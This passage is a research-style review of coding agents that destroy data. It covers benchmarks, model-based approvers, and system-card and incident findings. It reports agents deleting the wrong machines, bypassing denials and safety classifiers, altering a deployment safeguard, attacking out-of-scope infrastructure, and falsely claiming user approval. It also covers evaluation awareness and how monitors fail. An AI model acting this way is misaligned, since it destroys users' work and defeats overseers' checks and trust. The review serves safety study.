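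Caper did better without the conversation, probably because the hidden damage in the test set is never part of the user's request. In ordinary work, though, an approver needs the conversation to know whether the user wanted the files deleted.

Wu and colleagues tested five existing approvers that judge by text on the same tasks.

| Existing approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
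|---|---|---|
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 67.6% | 0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |

These approvers blocked few twins mainly because they rarely blocked the tools at all. Auto mode stopped the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one at the same rate, and Qwen3Guard blocked nothing. More harm occurred with TS-Guard than with no approver. TS-Guard blocked something in most tasks but rarely the harmful command, so it may have blocked steps that would have let the agent notice the problem.

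Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, so their result does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it. But when they replaced that classifier with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. This makes the missing evidence the likely explanation for the auto mode result.

Observed effects also require a competent approver. With a weaker model in that role, showing the effects cut blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Leaving the decision to the agent did not work well either. YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes, but 35.3% of the 102 runs on dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Harm occurred in three of the 66 runs where the agent undid something and in 33 of the 36 where it undid nothing.

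Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, a set of 682 tasks by other researchers in which the danger is often visible in the command. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. In the tasks about destroying data, however, the rates were 13.0% with auto mode and 14.3% with Caper, a difference of about one task. CARE was slightly better than Caper at preventing files from being destroyed. The text of a command such as `rm -rf src` already shows most of what an approver needs to know.

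Restoring a snapshot also cannot undo anything outside the container, so Caper turns the network off. If an agent proposed `terraform destroy`, or the `curl` request that deleted PocketOS's database, Caper would observe only an attempt to connect. The approver would again have to work out the effect from the text of the command. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox and delay the damage, a case that neither test set covers.

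### Stating what counts as deletion

An approver also needs to know exactly what a rule covers. Beno (2026) studied this in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, using decision models, which return a probability for each question rather than text. They are fast and cheap enough to check every action. Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for his own approval product, took a median of 120 milliseconds to check an action against 27 rules.

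Beno used 2,643 synthetic tool calls to compare rules written as one-sentence definitions with rules that also had a list of examples and counterexamples. Beno measured recall (the share of rule violations that a model detected) and the share of harmless actions on which at least one of 23 restrictive rules raised an alarm.

Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of violations with definitions alone and 98.2% with the lists. Its interruptions of harmless actions fell from 77 of 252 (30.6%) to 12 (4.8%). Recall rose by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points on all 23 models that Beno could compare, and false alarms per rule fell on 21 of them. On 60 harmless actions from new scenarios, Jev's interruptions fell from 15 to four.

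Small errors in individual rules add up because the approver checks 23 of them. Before the lists were added, Jev wrongly matched a rule only 2.5% of the time but would still have interrupted almost a third of the harmless actions.

The lists in the rule for permanent deletion, for example, exclude dry runs such as `git clean -n`, `terraform plan` and `kubectl delete --dry-run=client`. They also exclude moving files to the trash, which a separate Beno rule allows by default. They include `trash-empty` and emptying a file with `truncate -s 0`. Other rules cover forced pushes, deleted branches and `git reset --hard`.

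The list also accepts `mv x ~/.Trash/` as recoverable, even though it could overwrite a file already in the trash, so a longer rule needs checking too.

The rule covers the deletion of generated files, so it matches `rm -rf node_modules` and blocks it by default, even though `node_modules` usually holds downloaded packages that one command can restore. In Beno's figures, this is a correct detection, so it is not among the 4.8% of needless interruptions. A developer who clears such directories every day would be interrupted more often than that. Wu and colleagues instead count the removal of build products as harmless, which is one reason not to compare the two papers' error rates directly.

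Beno's test also favours the longer rules because models wrote and labelled its cases under a rulebook containing the same detailed boundaries. A "miss" under the short definition may therefore sometimes be a reasonable narrower reading. A team that writes a rule against deletion should still say whether it covers dry runs, the trash and build products, because the approver will otherwise have to guess.

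### Misses and interruptions in 1,000 commands

Dangerous commands are rare, so even a low error rate on harmless ones can produce most of the blocks. Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 commands in one long session, and five of them would destroy something the user had not agreed to lose. Assume also that the published rates apply and that errors are independent.

With both stages of auto mode, 0.85 of the five destructive commands would get through on average (5 × 0.17), and the chance that at least one does is about 61% (1 − 0.83⁵). Auto mode would also needlessly block about four of the other 995 commands on average (995 × 0.004), so roughly half of all blocks would be correct. If only one of the 1,000 commands were destructive, about one block in six would be correct.

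| Approver | Expected misses among 5 | Needless blocks or alarms among 995 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage only | 0.3 | 85 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.9 | 4 |
| Jev 1.14, definitions only | 0.2 | 304 |
| Jev 1.14, with examples | 0.1 | 48 |

The rows for Jev use Beno's rate for harmful actions on which no relevant rule raised an alarm. That rate was 3.1% with definitions and 1.3% with examples. The rows for Jev and auto mode come from different test sets, so the two versions of each approver can be compared only with each other.

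If five of 1,000 commands were destructive, a person who had to answer a prompt for every command would miss about four of the five, assuming they caught 13.6% of destructive commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

Using only auto mode's first stage would result in 85 needless blocks per thousand commands. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session, so it would do so long before the thousandth command. This weakens the case for using the first stage alone, which is that a needless block usually just makes the agent try again, while a miss could destroy a database.

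## Whether agents use the safeguards without being told

An approver has less to catch if the agent proposes safe commands. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "delete the old login branch", and three branches have "login" in their names. The agent could use the safer `git branch -d`, which won't delete a branch with unmerged commits, instead of `git branch -D`, which will. It could first list the branches and check when each last changed. Or it could ask the user which branch to delete.

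A safer command limits the damage from a wrong guess, checking makes a wrong guess less likely, and asking the user removes the need to guess. An agent may do one of these without the others. For example, it might list all three branches, pick the wrong one and delete it with `-D`.

The main results of the two benchmarks below are only indirect evidence, because they mostly measure whether the agent did something harmful or changed the wrong things. An agent that previews a deletion and then deletes the wrong branch may score the same as one that deletes it without a preview. The main results do not include the most direct evidence, which would be a count of how often agents choose a dry run, a trash command or `--force-with-lease` without being told to.

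### Instructions that leave out the target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called UnderSpecBench to test how agents handle vague instructions. The benchmark contains 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting stale branches, cleaning generated files out of a Git project and restarting a test deployment. Each draws on a real incident, a published vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

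Every task comes in 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether they place the work on a contained development system or a shared production one. The files, tools and correct action stay the same, so any consistent difference in behaviour should come from the wording.

The agents ran in isolated containers with permission prompts turned off. They used real Git and `make`, but simulated versions of larger tools such as `kubectl`. After each run, a script compared the changes with a list of what the agent should and should not have changed. A run was a safe success if the agent took the intended action on the right object and did nothing more. It was an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or went further than the task required, for instance by using too broad a command on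 the right object.

Ji and colleagues tested three models in the open-source agent OpenCode and tested two of them again in the model developers' own harnesses. The table gives percentages of all scored runs.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Asked the user | Stopped after analysis, a plan or a dry run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 10.4 |
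| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 25.7 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 7.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 18.6 |

In the remaining runs, the agent refused or stopped without a useful reply. Every configuration overstepped more often than it succeeded safely. The range for oversteps in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, is higher because it covers only the runs in which the agent acted. The paper also reports an "under completion" rate, which cannot be right as defined, because adding it to the first two columns gives more than 100% in every row.

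The outcome depended most on how precisely the instruction identified the target. Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the instruction named a unique object. When it used a phrase that matched several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were safe successes, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Asking which object was meant would have been sensible, but even with the vaguest targets, Claude Code with Haiku acted in 36.4% of runs and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 in 81.3%.

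The results for clearly named targets come closest to measuring which command agents choose. Agents were told which object to change, but they still exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. The published rate combines cases where the command was too broad with cases where the agent changed something outside the task.

Agents hardly responded to the amount of damage they could do. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems, and were about equally likely to get the action right in both. Ji and colleagues note that they tested only two levels of potential damage, which makes this comparison weaker than the one for targets. Even so, a careful person would probably check more before deleting something in production, and these results show little sign that the agents did.

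The type of system made a larger difference. Agents exceeded the scope in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and similar work, 59.8% on deployment and traffic, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared settings. Editing a routing rule or a retention period can affect services that the user did not mention, whereas deleting a branch affects one branch.

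### When agents ask

Haiku asked the user in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. The pattern was less regular for vaguer actions. In Claude Code, Haiku's rate rose from 30.2% to 63.1% at the third of four levels of vagueness, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a concrete question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while a vague goal does not.

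How often a model asks questions also depends on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a harness with a dedicated tool for questions.

That advice is reasonable, but the figures do not show that the extra questions prevented damage. A question helps only when the agent would otherwise have guessed wrongly. With Codex-5.1-mini, the overstep rate was almost the same in Codex (32.6%) and OpenCode (32.2%), while safe successes were less common in Codex. The extra questions seem to have replaced some runs that would have gone well and others in which the agent would have stopped anyway.

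The table's last column includes agents that only analysed the problem or wrote a plan. It leaves out any agent that ran a preview and then the real command, which is how people normally use previews, so it isn't a count of dry runs either. A model sorted the runs into categories, and a human checker agreed with it on 85 of 100 cases.

The benchmark has other limits. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and more capable ones are now available. Each task accepts only one safe action, so the script may mark down a reasonable alternative. A real project also contains clues that the containers lack, such as a colleague's message about which branch is finished.

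### Risky shortcuts in ordinary projects

A clear instruction can still leave the agent to choose between a safe method and a risky one. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice more directly. The full benchmark has 716 tasks, and Wu and colleagues drew from it the 682 tasks they used to compare approvers. Each task gives a model a project with source code, settings and a Git history, and lets it run commands in a container.

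The tasks fall into three groups:

- In 289 tasks, an attacker has hidden instructions in a project file or in a tool's output.
- In 186 tasks, nobody is attacking and the request is reasonable, but the agent can carry it out in a safe or a risky way. For example, it could reset a whole database or apply a migration that changes only the necessary part.
- In 241 tasks, the request looks reasonable, but a README file, a code comment or a setting indicates that carrying it out directly would be unsafe.

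Hu and colleagues scored the runs mainly with rules. Each task had a list of harmful command patterns, and general checks tested for effects such as destroyed files, leaked data and loosened permissions. They then used a model to look for harm that the rules missed, but it could not mark a run as safe if the rules had flagged it.

The table shows the share of runs with a harmful action for five of the 13 models, and the average for all 13. It excludes runs in which the model failed at the task without doing harm, or refused even though a safe method was available.

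| Model | All tasks | Safe or risky method | Warning in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| GLM-5 | 71.0% | 66.3% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.6% | 74.8% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 75.9% | 91.9% |
| All 13 models | – | 68.3% | 82.5% |

Opus 4.6 did best overall. Across all runs, it completed 31.0% of the tasks safely and justifiably refused 7.7%. It caused harm in about 47% and failed or refused needlessly in 14.5%.

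The middle group is the most relevant to whether agents choose safer commands. Its requests are legitimate and can be carried out safely, so the agent should not refuse them. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can either move files listed in an index or use a clean-up routine that may delete a cache shared with other people. Even the best model did something harmful in 60.2% of its counted runs in this group.

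The tasks with warnings test whether agents check before they act. In these tasks, a warning in a project file often fails to prevent harm, but the results don't show why. An agent may never have opened the README, in which case it needs to check more files before acting, or it may have read the warning and gone ahead, in which case it needs to take what it reads more seriously.

Some models recognized the danger too late. In 9.0% of its harmful runs, Opus 4.6 backed out only after the harm had occurred. Stopping then can still prevent further damage, but it doesn't restore deleted data.

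These rates don't measure how often agents lose data, because harm includes security problems such as leaked information, and a run can count as harmful because a command matched a pattern, even if no file was lost. Hu and colleagues also built every task around a danger, which most everyday requests don't contain. On 100 of the tasks, three different harnesses gave similar average rates, between 67.8% and 70.5%. None of them was Claude Code or Codex, whose instructions and approval systems might have prevented some of the harm.

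SABER and UnderSpecBench use different tasks and mostly different models, but in both, signs that an action could do serious damage did not reliably make the agents more careful.

### Preserving a user's edits

An agent can also lose data when somebody else is working in the same folder. Suppose an agent is renaming a function in `app.py` while the user corrects a date in the same file. The agent's tests fail, so it runs `git restore app.py` to start again. This discards both the agent's changes and the user's uncommitted correction. Running `git diff app.py` first would have shown an edit that the agent did not make.

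The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a destructive-actions evaluation in which OpenAI deliberately puts a user's changes and data where the model might overwrite them in its working environment. One score measures whether the model leaves them intact, and a combined score also requires it to complete the task correctly.

The scores changed between this card, from July, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April.

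| Model | Avoidance, April card | Avoidance, July card | Avoidance and correct work, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in OpenAI's April card and 0.88 in its July card. OpenAI notes that its comparison values come from recent versions of older models and may differ from those published at launch. The 0.88 is therefore a safer comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.83, which comes from the same card.

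OpenAI says Sol's avoidance score is slightly below GPT-5.5's. If the scores measure the share of tasks in which a model preserved the user's data, Sol failed in about 17 of every 100 tasks and GPT-5.5 in about 12. OpenAI gives no sample size or margin of error with the scores, so the difference could be partly chance.

An agent that gives up early overwrites nothing, so a model can score well on avoidance by doing very little. The combined score corrects for this by counting only cases where the agent finishes the task correctly and preserves the user's data. GPT-5.5 and Sol each did both in fewer than half of the cases. Both models usually preserved the data, so many of the other cases were probably ordinary failures at difficult work.

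The test also measures only whether a model overwrites other people's changes. A model with a good score could still delete home directories, as GPT-5.6 did. In the statement Willison quotes, OpenAI traced those deletions mainly to a mistake with the `$HOME` variable.

### Training agents to undo only their own work

Undoing work in a shared folder is harder than leaving a file alone. When a user says "undo what you did", the agent has to tell its own changes from the user's, perhaps after hours of work, and a command that restores whole files can easily erase the user's changes too. OpenAI therefore trained its agents to reverse their own changes after long sessions while protecting simulated user work.

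Two further scores in the April card measure the result on difficult, long sessions.

| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 was far better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at undoing its own work completely, but only slightly better at preserving the user's work. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the ordinary avoidance test but only 0.08 on preserving the user's work in this test. An agent that rarely overwrites a user's edits during normal work may still destroy them when someone asks it to undo its own.

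A score of 0.57 is too low for a user to rely on the model to tell the two sets of changes apart. It is safer to commit before asking an agent to undo anything, or to give the agent its own Git worktree, a separate copy of the working files linked to the same history. Restoring a file there does not affect the user's uncommitted edits in the main copy.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a different test of destructive behaviour, which places models in workplace applications such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items that make mistakes easy. Every task has a safe solution. Without written rules on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

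This is encouraging, but clicking through an email program differs from running shell commands. A simulation in the same card is closer to coding work. OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them from the same point. An automatic monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's continuations (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). This category includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also actions unrelated to data loss, such as disabling a monitoring system.

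These rates are hundreds of times lower than those in SABER and UnderSpecBench. Newer models may explain part of the gap, but the choice of tasks probably explains much more. The benchmarks select situations where a careless action does harm, while most coding tasks give the agent no chance to destroy anything important. A low rate matters more when an agent runs thousands of tasks, because one of them may involve the production database.

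Evaluation awareness may partly explain Astra's better behavior. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this check could have missed awareness that didn't appear in the models' written reasoning.

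### What written instructions change

OpenAI repeated the workplace test after giving the models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for confirmation. The rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to zero for the smaller Terra and Luna. Sol's overall rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's was already low and barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

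OpenAI also trains its models to follow such a policy, so a similar policy might help less with a model that lacks that training. Sol disrupted a service slightly more often with the policy (1.0%) than without it (0.8%).

The evidence for coding is less clear. OpenAI says it tested and deployed models before GPT-5.6 with extra prompts meant to keep them from overwriting data. It then trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without "extra cautious prompting", while also making the model more autonomous. Sol's lower avoidance score could come from the missing prompts, the changed training or the model itself. Testing the same model with and without the prompts would isolate their effect, but the card doesn't report such a test.

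A written instruction can fail even when it is relevant, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Still, it costs little to add one. A user could put the following in the project instructions:

```
Before you delete or overwrite anything, list what the command will affect.
Use a dry run, the trash or --force-with-lease where one is available.
If several things match my request, or you cannot restore the target, ask me.
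```

These instructions cover all three behaviours. They name specific safeguards because "be careful" leaves the agent to decide what care involves. They limit asking to conditions the agent can check, because asking before every command would train the user to say yes. Nobody has measured the effect of this exact wording.

Where the user writes a warning probably also matters. The warnings in SABER were in README files, comments and settings, so the agent had to find them and work out what they implied. OpenAI gives the model its confirmation policy directly, in the form of a rule. If a folder must not be deleted, it makes sense to say so in the project instructions as well as in the folder's README.

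The UnderSpecBench results suggest that an even simpler measure is to name the target exactly. "Delete the branch `login-test-2`" leaves the agent much less to guess than "delete the old login branch". But mentioning that the work was on a production system made almost no difference in that benchmark, so a user who wants extra care in production should say what the agent must do differently.

### The test that deleted a home directory

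In August 2026, in the Claude Opus 4.8 case mentioned alongside the GPT-5.6 deletions, the agent recognized a danger and built a safeguard against it, but destroyed data while testing the safeguard. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, gives his own account in *Bad news* (2026).

Guillemot first asked Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, to give each of his agents a part of `/tmp` that would be cleared automatically, so that they wouldn't fill the directory. Fable pointed out that this could delete files an agent was still using, and wrote a script to detect active agents. Guillemot told it the script seemed too complicated.

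Fable then started a critical review of its own design, which Guillemot had not requested. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the system switched first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a symbolic link in `/tmp` can point to a directory elsewhere, so a careless clean-up could delete files outside `/tmp`. It wrote a deletion script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by trying to delete his home directory.

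Guillemot writes only that the protection did not work. The report that the clean-up step reused the test's variable comes from Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. In simplified form, that would look like this:

```
target="$HOME"
check_target "$target"   # correctly reports a dangerous path
rm -rf "$target"         # meant to remove the test's own files
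```

This script is an illustration, not the one Opus 4.8 wrote. Its safeguard passes its test but protects nothing, because the last line calls `rm` directly. Guillemot's shorter account does not mention a separate clean-up step, so the exact sequence is uncertain.

Either way, the agent ran the test on a target that Guillemot needed to keep. It could have tested the same rule on a new directory containing one worthless file. It could also have had the script print the path it was about to delete, or run the test in a container with no access to the home directory. The agent had checked for one danger, the symbolic links, but it ran an irreversible test without asking first.

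Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model contributed, because Fable might have detected the reused variable. Nobody has reported giving Fable the same test, so this is speculation.

Guillemot had many of his files on GitHub. Fragments of others survived in places such as Git data, session logs and `/tmp`, and he used Codex to piece them together. He still lost the development environment he had built over many years.

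The developer whose working files Claude Code reached through Windows junctions had a similar experience. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which relies on a since-deleted Reddit post, reports that the agent's clean-up script had a safeguard for linked folders. But it protected only the links at one level, and the script deleted the contents of folders nested below them. The losses included parts of the `.git` directory, so the developer could not use the project's history to restore the rest.

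## What agents do when a safeguard stops them

In both of those accidents, the safeguard failed to refuse a dangerous command. When a safeguard does refuse, the agent can respond in four ways:

- Stop, report the refusal and leave the task unfinished.
- Ask the user for permission and wait for an answer.
- Find a permitted route to the same goal, such as moving a file to the trash when a rule forbids `rm`.
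- Defeat the block, either by producing the forbidden effect another way or by changing the setting behind the refusal.

An agent that stops or asks leaves the decision to the user. Finding a permitted way to do the task is often more useful because the work continues, and harnesses encourage this by showing the agent why a command was blocked. But an agent looking for a permitted alternative may end up bypassing the safeguard, and it can be hard to tell whether it has.

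### One command, two interpretations

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the branch `login-test-2`. The agent runs `git branch -d login-test-2`, and Git refuses because the branch has unmerged commits. Git's error message gives `git branch -D` as the command to run if the user is sure they want to delete the branch. The agent runs that command, and Git deletes the branch.

Many teams squash their work when they merge it, combining a branch's commits into a single new commit on the main branch. Git then treats the old branch as unmerged, even though the main branch contains all its changes. People usually delete such a branch with `-D`, and the agent was permitted to do the same if it first compared the two branches and found nothing missing. But if the branch held a week of unmerged work and the agent skipped the comparison, it bypassed a check that had correctly detected the danger.

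The commands that delete the branch are the same in both cases, so judging the agent requires knowing what it checked beforehand and what the user had agreed to lose. A test of agents therefore needs a rule for which alternatives count as failures, and the results depend heavily on that rule.

### OpenAI's tests of refused actions

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of how models respond to Auto-review, a second model that reviews a Codex agent's requests to go beyond its sandbox. Each run takes place in a simulated office environment and begins just after Auto-review has denied a request. The denial message tells the model not to try anything substantially similar. The model passes if it ends the task or looks for a safer alternative. It fails if it retries a similar command or exploits the test's poorly configured Auto-review to bypass review.

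At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Nearly all of Sol's failures were retries, and it bypassed the review in only 0.3% of runs. A retry is less serious than a bypass because the command can still go to the reviewer, which can refuse it again. OpenAI's text doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't tell how close to zero Astra's true failure rate is. Zero failures in 300 runs, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

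Both models did worse in a second test, where the barrier, such as an access-denied error or a content policy, came from the environment instead of the harness. Sol looked for another way to finish the task, against the restriction's purpose, in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. According to OpenAI, these were mostly low-stakes situations, and the models ran without outside controls that could have stopped many of the attempts. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them.

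Part of the gap between 5% and 64% probably comes from the scoring. A model that looks for a safer alternative passes the Auto-review test, but in the second test OpenAI wanted it to respect the barrier and not look for another way. The messages also differ. A denial from Auto-review includes guidance on what to avoid, while an access-denied error may include none. OpenAI did not test these two differences separately.

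In a third test, nothing blocked the model's commands. OpenAI took very difficult security exercises, some perhaps impossible, and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure outside the assignment. Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI warns that Astra's result is weak evidence about its behavior on other tasks, because the test involved only two planted services.

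The table also includes one row from OpenAI's workplace tests.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial by Auto-review | Retrying a similar command or bypassing the review | 5% | 0% |
| Barrier in the environment | Looking for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
| Hard security exercise | Attacking infrastructure outside the assignment | 55.4% | 0% |
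| Workplace tasks, without a confirmation policy | Circumventing a restriction | 0.4% | 0% |

How often Sol gets around a restriction varies by test, from 0.4% to 64%. The workplace rate may be low because few of those tasks led the model to a restriction. Astra did better than Sol in all four tests. On September 22, OpenAI added an appendix with Astra's results on updated versions of some of its alignment tests. The figures in the table come from the original versions.

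### Actions a user would strongly object to

OpenAI also uses a model to monitor its agents' behaviour and rate its severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a user would strongly object to, and the serious flags in OpenAI's simulation of past Codex tasks were at this level. The examples in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 include deleting cloud data without approval, hiding actions from security controls, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. In the severity 3 cases that OpenAI publishes, agents overstepped while trying to finish a user's task. Severity 4 applies only to behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI has not observed in Sol or Astra.

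One of these cases involved data loss. A user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, labeled 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed Git worktrees. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

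No safeguard had refused the original request. When Sol found a target missing, it treated permission to delete three particular machines as permission to delete any three. However, Git refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless the caller forces it. Sol forced the removal and so bypassed a check that could have protected the work on machine 6.

Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in both OpenAI's simulated tasks and the real internal use that OpenAI monitored. The card's text describes the absolute rates as low but gives no numbers.

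Two of Astra's severity-3 cases did involve a blocked action. In one, described in OpenAI's September card, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch, but a safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch. Astra changed the safeguard to allow an exception and tried to deploy. In the other, a user wanted fake accounts for testing. When the application denied access, Astra used greater privileges to add the accounts without asking.

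The deployment case is harder to judge because the user had explicitly requested what the safeguard forbade. But a rule about production deployments usually protects a whole team, and the person giving the instructions may not have the authority to suspend it. Astra could have reported the conflict and asked who could approve an exception.

In a third case, Astra set up a recurring agent to fix failing tests and merge code. It gave the agent more permissions than the job needed and turned off approval of individual actions, again without asking. Nothing had blocked Astra, but the new agent would run without a safeguard that could have stopped it later.

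Like the severity-3 flags, less serious flags were rarer with Astra (13.62% of tasks) than with Sol (19.46%). OpenAI found one exception, searching for credentials, which the monitor flagged more often with Astra than with Sol. This is worrying because the PocketOS deletion began when an agent searched for a token.

### Anthropic's evaluations and monitoring

Anthropic uses "reckless" for actions that ignore explicit or common-sense safety limits, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 evaluated "destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of user-assigned goals" and found overall that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes such actions.

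The cards for newer models have no separate section on these evaluations and rely more on an automated audit of the model's behaviour and on monitoring inside the company. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to get into a service by illegitimate means. Together, these attempts made up less than 0.01% of the model responses that Anthropic monitored.

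The September card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives the same upper limit and describes individual cases. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.) In the case closest to data loss, a check required the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 claimed an approval that the user had never given. The model had only mentioned the deletion to the user. The purpose of the deletion was to free computing capacity for an experiment.

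An approval check is much more reliable if the harness collects the answer directly from the user instead of through the agent. The team also needs to specify exactly what the approval covers. In the virtual machine case, the user had approved deleting machines, but not the ones the agent deleted.

Anthropic also describes a faulty security check that blocked all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands. The model tried to get past the check, but auto mode, which uses a model to approve Claude Code's actions, blocked the attempt. In fewer than 0.001% of completions, Fable 5.1 planned to start other agents with permission checks turned off, although it was running in auto mode. Auto mode blocked the one such attempt that Anthropic describes in detail.

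In the audit, Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models. It bypassed required human approval slightly more often than Opus 5 but less often than Mythos 5.

### Why agents keep going

The best-tested explanation is that agents interpret their instructions too permissively. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that coding models tend to assume an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, later changed only this factor in simulated security exercises with Astra, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed.

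According to OpenAI's September card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when its instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The model and the type of task stayed the same, so the wording very probably caused the difference. Deleting files is a different kind of action, but the result supports stating limits in an agent's instructions instead of expecting it to infer them.

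In a subset of runs chosen as likely to produce such behaviour, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, but often went ahead anyway. AISI also found that Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes continued after receiving only automated messages (27%). Asking protects data only if the agent waits for the user to answer. A harness that replies automatically while the user is away should make clear that its reply is not permission.

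Pressure to finish is a second explanation, with weaker evidence. OpenAI suspects that Sol oversteps partly because it is more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning efforts. It also found stronger effects when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, emphasizes persistence. That partly tests the explanation, but OpenAI published no figures. The planted-answer exercises were chosen for their difficulty, and the card doesn't compare them with easy ones. Still, a user who writes "do not stop until the task is finished" would do well to add that a refusal is a good reason to stop.

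Training may create some of this pressure. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks showed a login screen without giving the model a password, so the model earned a reward for getting past it. It then tested its models in environments that had not shown this problem during training. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess login details in every run and did something more serious in about 20% of them.

This suggests that models carry the habit over to new situations, but it does not prove that the faulty tasks caused it. Every released Claude model in the comparison also guessed in every run, and Anthropic did not compare them with a model trained without those tasks. Its audit found that around half of its computer-use environments either rewarded such behaviour or allowed it. Anthropic has temporarily removed those environments from future training and added tasks that discourage the behaviour.

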